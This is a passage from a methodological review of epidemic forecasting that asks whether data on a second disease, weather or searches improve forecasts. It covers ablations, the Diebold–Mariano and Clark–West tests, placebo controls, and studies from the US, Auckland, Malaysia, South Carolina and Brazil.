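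Bracher and Funk re-examined a 2026 *Nature* paper by Aygün and colleagues and found that its forecasting gain was concentrated where the newest count was later revised. The paper's AI-written program had a mean WIS of 25.9 for COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, 11% lower than the CDC ensemble's 29.1. In state-weeks where the newest count later changed by 1% or less, the two forecasts were equally good (relative WIS 1.00). Where it changed by more than a quarter, the program's relative WIS was 0.69. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total gain. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of it, and holiday counts are especially prone to revision.

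Comparing two teams' models would not show whether a second disease helped, even with identical data, because the models differ in many ways at once. A small change that uses no second disease can produce gains as large as those researchers hope to get from one. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) used one extra parameter to multiply forecasts by a factor that shrinks as predicted admissions add up, which imitates a population running out of susceptible people. This cut the MAE of three simple influenza models by 17.6%, 17.7% and 23.2%, and improved the combined COVID-19 forecast of all US teams by 5.2%. If a team used both that adjustment and RSV data and beat the combined forecast by 5%, RSV might have contributed nothing. Gibson and colleagues tested their adjustment with a proper ablation, comparing forecasts with and without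 it on the same dates.

### Testing the difference

Once two versions have forecast the same weeks, the evaluator can test whether the gap in their errors is larger than chance would produce. The standard method is the Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995. For each forecast, take the own-history model's error score minus the cross-disease model's:

d = score(own history) − score(cross-disease)

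The test statistic is the average of d divided by its standard error. A value above about 1.64 is evidence, at the 5% level, that the cross-disease model is better. Forecasts several weeks ahead overlap, so the standard error has to allow for correlation between neighbouring weeks.

This test is poorly suited to an ablation because the two models are nested: the own-history model is the cross-disease model with every helper weight set to zero. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) explains that if the true helper weights are zero, the two models have the same errors once the weights are known perfectly. In a real sample, a useless helper adds estimation error, so the cross-disease model should lose on average rather than tie, which biases the test against finding that a helper contains information. With a long training record, the two forecasts also become almost identical,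 and the statistic no longer follows the normal distribution that supplies the 1.64 cutoff.

Clark and West's test, from 2007, corrects for the noise. Let ŷ₁ be the own-history forecast, ŷ₂ the cross-disease forecast, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. The test averages

f = e₁² − e₂² + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²

The last term is the extra squared error that a useless helper would be expected to add by changing the forecast. The formula for f simplifies to 2 × (y − ŷ₁) × (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁), which is twice the own-history model's error times the change the helper made to the forecast. The test therefore checks whether the helper moved the forecast in the right direction. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) notes that the statistic can't be proved to follow a normal distribution in general, but that treating it as normal gives reasonably accurate results.

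In the influenza example, the own-history forecast was 206 and the forecast with RSV was 160. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Actual admissions | Squared error, own history | Squared error, with RSV | Plain difference | Clark–West difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 676 | 400 | +276 | +2,392 |
| 190 | 256 | 900 | −644 | +1,472 |
| 220 | 196 | 3,600 | −3,404 | −1,288 |

At 190 admissions, the RSV forecast is the worse one, yet the Clark–West difference still favours it. Including RSV correctly lowered the forecast, but by too much. Shrinking the RSV weight to give the halfway forecast of 183 would have reduced the miss to 7. A significant Clark–West result is therefore evidence that the helper contains information a better-tuned model might use, but a study that reports only this test has not shown that the helper made the issued forecasts more accurate.

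The Giacomini–White test suits a hospital better because it compares forecasting methods as people use them, including the errors from estimating weights on a limited stretch of data. When a study compares many helper diseases, a Model Confidence Set tests them together and discards the clearly worse models. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) uses all of these to compare complex models with a simple regression. The Clark–West correction works only for squared errors, so evaluating forecasts by WIS requires one of the other tests.

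### Five wins in six seasons

Testing whether the second disease improved the forecast requires many independent forecasts, but errors tend to be similar in neighbouring weeks and states, so the cautious approach is to count each season as one result.

Suppose the cross-disease model has the lower error in five of six seasons. If the two models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to have the lower error in any season, so there are 64 equally likely outcomes over six seasons. The cross-disease model wins exactly five seasons in six of those outcomes and all six in one, so it would win at least five by chance 7 times in 64, or about 11%.

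Six seasons are also too few to detect a real gain reliably. A model with a 70% chance of doing better in each season would win at least five of six only 42% of the time, so four wins and two losses are weak evidence either way.

Counting the seasons a model wins ignores the size of each difference. If adding RSV data lowers the MAE by 2 admissions in five winters and raises it by 15 in the sixth, the cross-disease model wins five of the six winters, but its average MAE is 0.8 higher. Studies should report the error for every season alongside the average. McDonald and colleagues, who had only seven months of forecasts, made no formal claims of significance and looked at whether their results held up under different kinds of analysis.

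### The same helper from another year

Even a properly run ablation can make the second disease look useful when it only provides information available from the time of year, as when OC43's winter peak seems to predict NL63's later one. A placebo test can reveal this. The evaluator replaces each winter's RSV counts with counts from the same weeks of a different winter, refits the model, and scores it on the same forecast dates. The substitute counts have the usual seasonal shape but no information about the winter being forecast.

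Suppose the own-history model has an MAE of 25. The numbers below are invented.

| MAE with another year's RSV | MAE with the right year's RSV | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | RSV has information specific to that winter |
| 21 | 20 | Most of the gain is the season |
| 20 | 20 | All of the gain is the season |
| 26 | 26 | RSV adds only estimation error |

If most of the gain comes from seasonality, the forecaster can add the week of the year to the own-history model and repeat the ablation. Calendar inputs need only a couple of columns and have no reporting delay.

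Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017), in *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, made forecasts for 95 US cities over ten seasons. They ran the same transmission models with no humidity data, with recorded humidity, with the average humidity for each date from 1979 to 2002, and with recorded humidity up to the forecast date and average humidity after it. For each forecast, they ranked the four approaches from 1 (smallest error) to 4. For errors over the next four weeks, the mean rank was 2.36 with average humidity, 2.56 with recorded humidity and 2.64 with none. Average humidity ranked better even though the recorded data included humidity after the forecast date, which a real forecaster would not have. The long-term average varies only by date and place, so the humidity data apparently helped by reflecting the season.

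McDonald and colleagues used a different placebo, replacing each indicator with random draws from its own history to check whether any extra column would stabilize the regression. The fake indicators gave essentially no improvement, so the real ones did contain information. Because random draws have no seasonal pattern, however, this test cannot detect an indicator that helps only by tracking the time of year.

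The placebo test takes its logic from experiments with many repeated trials. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, describe comparing two species measured in the same trial with pairs of species measured in different trials. If the link is stronger in the real pair than in all 19 substitute pairs, the p-value is 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 0.05. Epidemic forecasters rarely have that many independent winters, so the placebo test, like shuffling whole seasons, is weak because a few winters supply too few substitutes.

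Passing a placebo test does not prove a biological link either. Cobey and Baskerville (2016), in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, simulated pairs of strains and tested them against substitutes that kept the seasonal pattern and randomised the departures from it. The test often detected an influence between strains that did not affect each other. Kramer and colleagues tried similar substitutes with convergent cross-mapping on simulated influenza and RSV, and with 20 years of data the method almost never correctly classified independent viruses as independent. Both studies tested for interaction, not forecast accuracy. Swapping in whole winters from other years is also imperfect, because each winter depends partly on how many people the previous one left immune, which the swap does not preserve.

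### Extra members and selection steps

Many cross-disease forecasts combine several models, and averaging can lower error whatever data the models use. In the earlier example, averaging two forecasts with an RMSE of 30 lowered it to 26.8. If one of the two used RSV, replacing it with a second own-history model with the same accuracy and error correlation would have given the same gain. The proper control is therefore an ensemble of the same size, with an own-history model in place of the RSV model. If the ensemble with RSV is still more accurate, RSV has improved the forecast beyond the gain from averaging different models.

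Choosing between models by their test scores can produce an apparent improvement where there is none. If RSV data make no real difference in any of 50 states, but chance moves the measured difference in each state by about 10%, an evaluator who keeps whichever version scored better in each state will report an average improvement of about 4%. Choosing with only earlier seasons removes this false gain. But picking the model with the best recent record can improve forecasts even when every candidate is an own-history model, so the own-history control needs the same selection step to keep that improvement from being credited to RSV.

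Bracher and Funk examined an AI-written forecasting system that topped the real-time leaderboards in 2025–26. Before then, its developers had switched from selecting one model to combining several. Bracher and Funk point out that relative performance can also vary markedly over time, so the system's later success does not show which change was responsible.

A helper series can also act like an extra ensemble member inside a single regression, helping to average out noise. McDonald and colleagues suggest that their indicators worked partly this way in the 306 hospital regions, where case counts are noisy. The benefit was less clear for whole states, which have steadier counts. To separate this effect from information about RSV itself, a forecaster could compare the model that uses RSV counts with a control that instead uses another noisy measure of influenza, such as admissions in a neighbouring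 region.

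## Studies that added a second disease as an input

Forecasters who add recent counts of a second disease to a model often change something else at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what the second disease contributed. For example, Ma and colleagues' work on COVID-19 and influenza-like illness (ILI) in the United States includes one comparison that is close to a proper ablation and others that only look like one.

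### COVID-19 forecasts with ILI as an input

Ma and colleagues forecast weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead with influenza-like illness (ILI) as an added input, and forecast ILI with COVID-19 cases as an added input. Their 2022 preprint tests the forecasts on the period from July 2020 to October 2021. The 2023 article extends the test period to August 2022 and changes some of the inputs.

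For the whole country they fitted a separate lasso regression for each day from 1 to 28 days ahead, then added the daily forecasts up into weeks. In the preprint, the equation for cases l days after the latest day T has this form, with a separate weight on every value:

cases(T+l) = constant + last 7 daily counts + counts 7, 14, 21 and 28 days before the target day + 23 search terms + 6 weekday markers + ILI from one, two, three and four weeks earlier

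The equation for deaths uses the last seven daily death counts instead of the last seven case counts. The forecast horizon replaces any lag that is shorter than it.

The model has up to 44 candidate inputs, four of them ILI, and learns their weights from only the latest 56 days. Under ordinary least squares, the break-even formula from the section on overfitting implies that the four ILI inputs would have to remove 27% of the remaining noise variance (4 ÷ 15) before they improved the forecast. The lasso lowers that threshold by setting weak weights to zero. The 56 days also provide less evidence about ILI than 56 separate observations would, because each ILI input takes only about eight separate weekly values in that time.

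The version without ILI is the same kind of regression, trained on the same number of days. The table lists the MAE of the preprint's national forecasts.

| Target | Weeks ahead | Same as last week | Lasso without ILI | Lasso with ILI | Change from adding ILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 1,370 | 1,184 | 1,124 | −5.0% |
| Deaths | 2 | 2,111 | 1,582 | 1,595 | +0.8% |
| Deaths | 3 | 2,875 | 2,103 | 2,021 | −3.9% |
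| Deaths | 4 | 3,576 | 2,907 | 2,901 | −0.2% |
| Cases | 1 | 100,616 | 81,378 | 78,427 | −3.6% |
| Cases | 2 | 170,080 | 155,506 | 148,768 | −4.3% |
| Cases | 3 | 223,748 | 226,736 | 206,004 | −9.1% |
| Cases | 4 | 275,351 | 305,721 | 275,916 | −9.7% |

Adding ILI made very little difference to the forecasts of deaths. The average gain over the four horizons is under 2%, and it may be only about 0.4%, because another table in the preprint gives the two-week error with ILI as 1,695 instead of 1,595. With the higher error, ILI made the two-week forecast 7% worse.

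For cases, the gains from adding ILI look larger and grow with the horizon, but at three and four weeks the lasso without ILI did worse than the naive forecast, which repeats the latest count. Adding ILI brought the four-week error down to almost exactly that of the naive forecast, in both MAE and RMSE (364,461 against 364,383). Ma and colleagues describe the model as degenerating to the naive forecast at these horizons. Adding ILI also lowered the correlation between forecast and outcome, from 0.85 to 0.81 at three weeks and from 0.69 to 0.64 at four.

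The largest gains came where adding influenza-like illness (ILI) data stopped the regression from overshooting. A stronger penalty, or averaging the forecast with the latest count, might have done the same without a second disease. The one- and two-week case forecasts are better evidence for ILI, since the regression beat the naive forecast there both with and without it, but those gains were about 4% over a 15-month test.

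Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding ILI. As described earlier, Ma and colleagues used random patterns from COVID-19 cases to convert weekly ILI into daily values, so the version with ILI is the median of 100 forecasts. It therefore had a little averaging that the version without ILI lacked, and its ILI inputs contained some information about past COVID-19 cases.

The longer test in the 2023 article gave similar results. With ILI as an input, the national case forecasts were barely more accurate at three weeks than simply repeating last week's count, and less accurate at four.

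### ILI forecasts with COVID-19 as an input

The preprint also tests the reverse, using COVID-19 cases to forecast national ILI. The MAE was 0.075 percentage points for a forecast that repeated the previous week's value, 0.067 for a regression on the last three values, and 0.063 for a lasso that also used search data. Adding COVID-19 cases to the lasso lowered the MAE to 0.056, an 11% reduction. In the 2023 article, adding them reduced MAE by 6.2% and RMSE by 9% on average across forecasts one and two weeks ahead.

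The 11% reduction is larger than any that adding ILI produced for national COVID-19 deaths, at any horizon, in the preprint, partly because of when the data were published. Ma and colleagues' "one week ahead" is the current week, for which the CDC has not yet published ILI. COVID-19 cases were published daily, so the state model could use cases from the same week whose ILI it was estimating. Some of those cases were also counted in the ILI figures, because the two illnesses share symptoms. Influenza had also nearly vanished in the winter of 2020–21. The gain is useful for getting next Friday's ILI figure early, but it provides almost no evidence about whether COVID-19 data help to forecast influenza.

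### The state models and the winner-takes-all ensemble

For individual states, Ma and colleagues built a new two-disease model, called the local model, and tested it against their earlier single-disease models.

As the preprint describes it, the local model forecasts the change in a state's weekly count from the week before. It reads five kinds of input:

- the state's previous weekly change
- estimates based on internet searches for every state in the same federal region
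- an estimate for the region
- an estimate for the country
- the latest change in ILI in every state in the region

For a state in a six-state region, the model has 15 inputs, six of them changes in ILI, and trains on 30 weeks of data. Because there are so many inputs, the model shrinks their weights heavily. With a single input, the method would halve the least-squares weight. The model also assumes that the correlation between changes in COVID-19 and changes in ILI is stable over time, which is a strong assumption for 2020 to 2022.

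For each forecast, the ensemble then uses the candidate model with the lowest mean squared error over a 15-week training period, a step called winner-takes-all. The single-disease benchmark works the same way, except that in the preprint it chooses from three models, while the joint ensemble chooses from those three plus the local model.

The MAEs below come from the 2023 article and are averages over states. The ILI errors are in percentage points.

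| Target | Weeks ahead | Same as last week | Single-disease model | Two-disease local model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 48.4 | 44.5 |
| Deaths | 2 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 57.0 |
| Deaths | 3 | 78.6 | 69.9 | 89.1 | 66.9 |
| Deaths | 4 | 93.9 | 89.8 | 109.4 | 80.0 |
| Cases | 1 | 4,312 | 3,925 | 4,008 | 3,641 |
| Cases | 2 | 7,188 | 6,818 | 7,041 | 6,246 |
| Cases | 3 | 9,741 | 9,325 | 9,684 | 8,332 |
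| Cases | 4 | 11,840 | 11,832 | 12,329 | 11,202 |
| ILI | 1 | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| ILI | 2 | 0.308 | 0.279 | 0.291 | 0.230 |

The ensemble had the lowest MAE in every row. Averaged over the four horizons, its MAE was 62.1 deaths a week per state, about 7% lower than the single-disease model's 66.7. For cases, its MAE was about 8% lower.

The local model, the only part of the ensemble that uses ILI, did worse than the single-disease model at all four horizons for both deaths and cases. For deaths, the gap was 4% at one week, 5% at two, 27% at three and 22% at four. From two weeks on, the local model also did worse than a forecast that repeated last week's value. Its one advantage for COVID-19 was a lower RMSE for deaths one week ahead (84.5 against 91.7), so it made fewer very large errors at that horizon.

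A model that is worse on average can still improve an ensemble if it is better in some identifiable weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the single-disease model is off by 50 deaths when deaths are rising and by 40 when they are falling, while the local model is off by 40 and 60. If rising and falling weeks are equally common, the single-disease model's average error is 45 deaths and the local model's is 50, but a forecaster who always picked the better model for each week would be off by only 40.

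In Georgia, the ensemble forecast deaths with the local model from July to October 2021 and from January to March 2022, when deaths were mostly rising or near a peak, and returned to the single-disease model in the months after each peak. After the Omicron peak in early 2022, the local model overshot and was slow to come down, which Ma and colleagues attributed to a misleading ILI signal. North Carolina and other states looked similar. This switching is the project's most interesting finding, because models that use only a disease's own history are weakest at turning points. However, the 15-week rule chooses a model by its recent errors, so the switches show when the local model had been forecasting well but not whether ILI was the reason.

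Neither state comparison isolates the effect of ILI. The ensemble had one more candidate model than the benchmark, and an extra candidate can lower the error whatever data it uses. The local model and the single-disease benchmark differ in much more than ILI, because the local model fits each state separately and uses data from neighbouring states, while the benchmark chooses among several models. ILI could have improved the local model without making it as accurate as the benchmark, or it could have worsened a model that would otherwise have been competitive.

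The study did not test the same local model without the ILI inputs, either alone or in the ensemble. If the ensemble without ILI inputs also cut the error by 7%, ILI would have added nothing.

The gains also differed between the two tests. In the shorter test, the ensemble's advantage for deaths was 7 to 9% at one to three weeks and 2% at four weeks. In the longer test, it was 4 to 6% at one to three weeks and 11% at four weeks. A steady relation between ILI and later COVID-19 deaths should produce more consistent gains.

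For ILI, the local model was slightly more accurate than the single-disease model for the current week (MAE 0.175 against 0.178) but less accurate one week ahead (0.291 against 0.279). COVID-19 data apparently helped the local model only when they covered the same week as the target. The one-week figures also need some caution because the RMSEs for all five methods match those in the preprint to three decimal places, even though the later test period is ten months longer. Some of these figures may therefore come from the shorter period.

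Ma and colleagues also compared the ensemble with forecasts that other teams had submitted to the CDC. Its MAE was 21% higher for state deaths and 5% lower for state cases than that of all teams' combined forecast. The other teams had forecast in real time, so they could not use later revisions to the data. Ma and colleagues took case and death counts from a source that does not revise its past data, but their ILI figures could include later revisions, which they expect to have little effect.

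### A real-time test with confirmed influenza

The "plusCOVID" entries in the 2021–22 FluSight season, described in the previous section, avoid two of these problems. The team forecast in real time, and the target was laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions, which excluded COVID-19 patients who merely had similar symptoms.

Judging by their labels, the entries in each pair differed only in whether they used COVID-19 data. Adding the data cut the relative WIS by 10 to 15%, but all four entries were still worse than the baseline. This resembles the four-week case forecasts, where adding the second disease mostly improved a regression that was doing badly. The test also covers only one influenza season, which was unusual because the Omicron wave of COVID-19 arrived in the middle of it.

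### Nine viruses in Auckland

Albrecht and colleagues ran the most demanding test of whether virus data improve forecasts, comparing models with and without the data, and found no consistent gain. They forecast the daily number of severe acute respiratory infections admitted to two Auckland hospitals that serve about 900,000 people. The hospitals tested consenting patients for nine viruses: influenza, RSV, rhinovirus, three parainfluenza viruses, human metapneumovirus, enterovirus and adenovirus. Between 60% and 100% of patients had a test. Surveillance ran from May to early October each year from 2012 to 2019, which gave 152 days of data per winter.

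They used two neural networks, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and DeepAR, and ran each of them with four sets of inputs:

- the admissions series alone
- admissions plus the nine virus series
- admissions plus five series that split the admissions by age
- admissions plus all 14 extra series

Starting in 2014, they retrained the models for every day of each winter and forecast the next 21 days. They chose the networks' settings using only earlier forecast dates, a search that took more than 70,000 hours of processor time. They measured the average error as a percentage of the true value, separately for each of the six test winters.

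This design avoids several weaknesses of the US work. The architecture stays the same when the virus data are added, the forecasts move forward in time, and the smoothing uses no data from later days. The virus data were directly relevant because every patient who tested positive was also part of the target. The hospitals had the results by the end of each day, which removes the reporting delay that weakens most helper series.

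The Temporal Fusion Transformer, using default settings and only admissions data, was among the most accurate models overall. Adding virus data did not consistently improve it, and its error rose in some winters. DeepAR did not consistently benefit from virus data either, but it improved slightly when given admissions by age group, perhaps because admissions of babies under one tended to rise before the total did. The most useful extra input therefore came from the admissions data itself.

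Albrecht and colleagues then looked for a reason by correlating total admissions with each virus, on the same day and up to three weeks earlier. Influenza generally had a strong positive correlation with admissions and rhinovirus a negative one, which suggests that rhinovirus circulates before admissions climb. In principle, that early signal could help forecasting, but the relations changed from winter to winter. They cite 2013, 2016 and 2018 as examples for rhinovirus, and 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2019 for influenza.

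A network trained on two to seven earlier winters learns how rhinovirus related to admissions in those winters, and the relation could easily be different in a new one. Splitting a modest number of severe cases among nine viruses also gives sparse, noisy series, which Albrecht and colleagues suggest may not properly reflect each virus's spread.

Six test winters are too few to show whether the virus data contain no usable information beyond the admissions themselves, or whether the information is there but takes more winters to learn. The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers filled the unobserved summer months with zeros, so well over half of each year in the training data was artificial.

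The target is also broader than a single disease. Data on individual viruses did not help to forecast the total, but the test leaves open whether rhinovirus counts, for example, would help to forecast influenza. The total may well be the more useful target for a hospital manager planning beds, and the simpler model was enough to forecast it.

### Influenza as a predictor of RSV in Malaysia

In the Malaysian regression introduced earlier, Md Iderus and colleagues found that the previous week's influenza count was a statistically significant predictor of RSV (p = 0.012). They used 45,817 tests from eight years, of which 6,545 were positive for RSV and 1,770 for influenza. They did not test the model on new weeks, so the result does not show whether influenza counts improve RSV forecasts.

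They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which improves with a closer fit to the data and worsens with each extra coefficient; lower scores are better. The final model scored more than 12 points lower than the versions without external inputs. But it added four external terms at once: the pandemic indicator, holidays in the current week, holidays in the week before, and influenza. It also had two more terms for its own past errors than the initial model.

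Influenza's share of the improvement can be estimated from its test statistic of 2.5. Squaring this gives about 6.3, and subtracting the AIC penalty of 2 for one coefficient leaves roughly 4 AIC points. Over 415 weeks, that corresponds to about 1% less error variance, which would reduce the model's typical error of about six cases a week by around 0.03 of a case. This is the expected gain on new weeks if the relation is real and stays the same, and if the researchers had chosen the lag before they saw the data.

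The researchers had not chosen influenza as an input in advance. They removed persistence and seasonality from each series, then screened ten candidate inputs at lags of zero to four weeks. Three of the 50 correlations were significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce two or three if the series were unrelated. Influenza was significantly correlated with RSV only in the same week, yet the final model uses influenza from the week before.

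The pandemic indicator may also have affected the result. It equals 1 for every week of 2020 and 2021, including the weeks before restrictions began in early 2020. Both viruses were probably still circulating normally then, so RSV would have been well above the level the indicator allowed for, and a positive weight on influenza could make up some of the difference. The hospitals recorded 202 influenza cases in 2020 and one in 2021, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Refitting the model without 2020 and 2021 would test it.

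Md Iderus and colleagues attribute the association to shared seasons and an overlapping population of susceptible children, and they caution that counts for a whole population cannot show interference between viruses. A forecaster could still use the association if it held up in new seasons. The data already exist to test this by fitting the model with and without influenza to 2017–2022 and comparing the one-week forecasts for 2023 and 2024. RSV peaked between January and March in 2023 but between July and September in 2024, so these years would be a hard test of whether influenza improves a model that expects the usual season.

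### Three diseases and one total in South Carolina

In a related study, Saha and colleagues forecast influenza, COVID-19 and RSV admissions in South Carolina separately, added up the results, and compared the sum with the forecast from a single model trained to predict total admissions. Both approaches used boosted trees. The test covered target weeks from 15 November 2025 to 21 February 2026.

| Weeks ahead | MAE, sum of three forecasts | MAE, one forecast of the total | Change |
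|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.1 | 80.6 | −19% |
| 2 | 200.1 | 200.1 | 0% |
| 3 | 205.7 | 184.0 | −11% |
| 4 | 217.6 | 156.1 | −28% |

The single model also had the lower error at all four horizons in forecasts issued before the outcomes were known. This is useful for hospitals, which need beds for all three diseases together.

This comparison is weaker evidence about whether adding a second disease improves a forecast, because it doesn't test any influenza model with and without RSV counts. The model that forecasts the total uses the combined history of all three diseases, so it might benefit from the relations among them. But it also has its own settings and selection of inputs, and it applies a single correction factor at the end, while the sum adds up three forecasts that each have their own. These differences could also affect its accuracy.

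Four weeks ahead, the boosted trees had an MAE of 191 admissions for influenza alone, and a random forest with the same inputs had 159. This difference of 32, from changing only the algorithm, is about half of the 61-admission gap between the two approaches to forecasting the total. The test also covered only one winter, and influenza accounted for most of the error.

The CDC's RSV series was too short for training, so Saha and colleagues reconstructed the weeks before late September 2024 from a state hospital series, using a conversion derived from 21 overlapping weeks. The conversion sets the RSV count to zero when the state series is below 88.5 hospitalisations a week and otherwise multiplies the state figure by about 0.197. Four years of RSV history therefore contain artificial zeros and a sudden jump at the threshold. A model that used these counts to help forecast influenza could learn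 the jump as if it were a real change in the epidemic.

### Dengue with Zika as an input

Borchering and colleagues built models that forecast dengue incidence every two weeks in Brazil and Colombia from seasonal terms, year effects and recent Zika incidence. As a control, they also fitted versions with chikungunya in place of Zika, because the same mosquitoes spread chikungunya but infection with it should not alter immunity to dengue.

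The chikungunya version tests why adding a second disease might improve dengue forecasts. If Zika and chikungunya improved them equally, the gain would probably come from the climate or the number of mosquitoes, and a direct measure of either might work as well. If Zika helped more, immunity would become a plausible explanation. Either result would be more informative than a comparison with a model that uses only past dengue data.

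Borchering and colleagues built the models to explain why dengue departed from its usual level, and they mainly report effect sizes, such as the associations in Brazil described earlier. These effect sizes do not show how much either input would reduce the error of dengue forecasts on new data.

An explanatory model with year effects can't be used directly for forecasting, because it estimates each year's effect from that year's data. Dengue in Brazil in 2015 ran at 2.2 times its level in the same fortnights of other years (95% interval 1.5 to 3.4), while in Colombia the ratio was 1.1, with an interval that includes no change (0.96 to 1.29). No forecaster could have known these ratios at the start of 2015. A fair test would drop the year effects, or estimate them only from the weeks already observed, and then compare the accuracy of dengue forecasts that use Zika data, chikungunya data or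 neither. Zika had one large epidemic in the region, so even that test would cover a single event in several places.

### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Target and added data | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, national, 2022 | US COVID-19 deaths and cases, with ILI | Same type of lasso with and without ILI, 2020–21 | MAE for deaths from 5% lower to 1% higher; for cases 4–10% lower | Largest gains only match "same as last week" |
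| Ma and colleagues, national, 2022 | US ILI, with COVID-19 cases | Same type of lasso with and without cases, 2020–21 | MAE 11% lower for the current week | Shared symptoms; almost no influenza |
| Ma and colleagues, state ensemble, 2023 | State COVID-19 deaths, with ILI | Ensemble with an extra two-disease member, against the single-disease version | MAE about 7% lower | Extra member also changes the ensemble |
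| Ma and colleagues, state local model, 2023 | State COVID-19 deaths, with ILI | Two-disease model against the single-disease version | MAE 4–27% higher | Models differ in more than ILI |
| FluSight entries, 2021–22 | Confirmed US influenza admissions, with COVID-19 | Two models, each with and without COVID-19, in real time | Relative WIS 10–15% lower | All four did worse than the baseline; one season |
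| Albrecht and colleagues | All severe respiratory admissions in two Auckland hospitals, with nine viruses | Two neural networks with and without virus data, 2014–19 | No consistent gain | Target is a total; sparse virus data |
| Md Iderus and colleagues | RSV in Malaysian children, with influenza | Fit to the same weeks only | Significant coefficient; forecast accuracy untested | Lag not fixed in advance; no new weeks |
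| Saha and colleagues | Total of three diseases in South Carolina | One model of the total against the sum of three | MAE 0–28% lower | No helper input removed; one winter |
| Borchering and colleagues | Dengue in Brazil and Colombia, with Zika or chikungunya | Effects of each added disease | Positive association in Brazil, none in Colombia | Measures association, not forecast error |

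## Weather, internet searches and other external inputs

Zika and chikungunya counts may have tracked dengue in Brazil only because the same climate suits all three diseases. A forecaster can instead add climate data to a model directly, along with data on internet searches, travel, wastewater, vaccination or public health restrictions. Some of these inputs replace the helper disease's case counts. How useful they are depends first on how much of each the forecaster knows on the forecast date.

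### What is known on the forecast date

| Input | Known on the forecast date | Usable in a three-week forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Week of the year, holidays, school terms | Every future value | The value for the target week |
| Temperature, humidity, rainfall | Past values, a weather forecast for a week or two, and long-run averages | Past weather, or an estimate for the target week |
| Searches, mobility, wastewater | Past values, often with a delay | The latest published value |
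| Vaccination | Doses given so far, sometimes a planned campaign | Coverage to date |
| Restrictions | Measures in force or already announced | Their current level, or an assumption about the future |

A regression includes these inputs as separate terms alongside the helper disease's lagged values. A boosted tree or neural network can also learn interactions between the two, for example by using RSV counts only during school terms.

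A model can use past weather or an estimate of the weather in the week being forecast. If weather affects a disease about a month later, as earlier studies suggest for dengue, recorded weather is enough for a four-week forecast. If it acts within days, the model needs an estimate for the target week, and training on recorded weather will give that estimate too much weight. Suppose each degree below normal adds 10 hospital admissions, and that when a three-week outlook predicts 4 degrees below normal, the temperature turns out to be 1 degree below on average. A model trained on recorded temperatures will add 40 admissions when it should add 10. Training on archived weather forecasts avoids this error. So does using the average weather for the date, which did better than recorded humidity in Shaman and colleagues' influenza forecasts.

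### Climate

Chen and Moraga, in *Assessing dengue forecasting methods* (2024), forecast weekly dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro for 2022 and 2023, with and without temperature and humidity. They trained each model on the previous six years of data, moving the window forward one week at a time. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in cases. SARIMAX is ARIMA with seasonal and external terms.

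| Weeks ahead | LSTM | LSTM + climate | ARIMA | SARIMAX + climate | Average of LSTM and ARIMA | Average of the two climate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9 | 71.4 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| 2 | 102.2 | 89.5 | 114.6 | 114.6 | 97.1 | 92.2 |
| 4 | 159.5 | 148.7 | 175.4 | 173.5 | 154.4 | 147.8 |
| 8 | 300.8 | 292.9 | 308.9 | 316.9 | 286.5 | 286.2 |
| 12 | 418.2 | 411.0 | 396.9 | 408.1 | 379.7 | 385.6 |

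Climate data lowered the LSTM's error by 17% one week ahead and by 7% at four weeks, but hardly changed the error of the ARIMA-type model. The paper's abstract reports a significant improvement for SARIMAX, which these figures don't support. The average of the two models without climate data had a lower error than the LSTM with climate data at one, eight and twelve weeks. The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both are averages of two models. In those columns, climate data lowered the error by 4 to 7% up to four weeks ahead and didn't lower it after that.

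Adding climate data made the tree models much worse. The random forest's one-week MAE rose from 89 to 410 cases, more than Rio's average of about 295 cases a week. A model that still made good use of last week's count would be unlikely to miss by that much, so the result probably reflects how the forest combined its inputs and is weak evidence about the value of climate data. Adding climate data from one to four weeks earlier also hurt the machine-learning models, which Chen and Moraga attribute to overfitting. In SARIMAX, the same lags reduced the error relative to ARIMA by 9% for forecasts four weeks ahead and 10% for those eight weeks ahead.

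SARIMAX uses the weather of the week being forecast, so if the test used recorded weather, the model's eight- and twelve-week forecasts relied on data that would not have been available when the forecasts were made.

In *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting*, Hong and Baker (2025) forecast RSV in 34 US states from weather, calendar and population data. Their model uses boosted trees to estimate next week's RSV from recent conditions, then passes those estimates to a neural network in place of real counts. It can therefore run for a year or more without new surveillance data, and it was the most accurate of the models they compared on these long forecasts. But a year-long forecast still needs weather data for each week it covers, so a forecast made without future RSV counts may still use future weather.

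All the models in that comparison had the same inputs, so it can't show whether the climate data improved the forecasts. RSV peaks at a similar time each year in many states, so a model with only the week of the year might do nearly as well. Northern states such as Minnesota would be the most informative places to test this, because RSV epidemics there have alternated between larger and smaller, and the week of the year can't distinguish a large year from a small one. Weather might not either, since the previous epidemic also changes how many children are immune.

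### Searches, mobility and policy

The most careful test of digital data, by McDonald and colleagues, is now several years old. It used five COVID-19 indicators drawn from insurance claims, a survey and Google searches. Adding these to a regression one at a time improved its predictions modestly, on average, between June and December 2020.

Most of the gain came when cases were flat or falling. When cases rose by more than 25% in a week, the claims data often made forecasts worse, and only the Google searches improved on the own-history regression on average. The indicators also tended to lead cases less clearly in upswings, when hospitals most need warning, than in declines.

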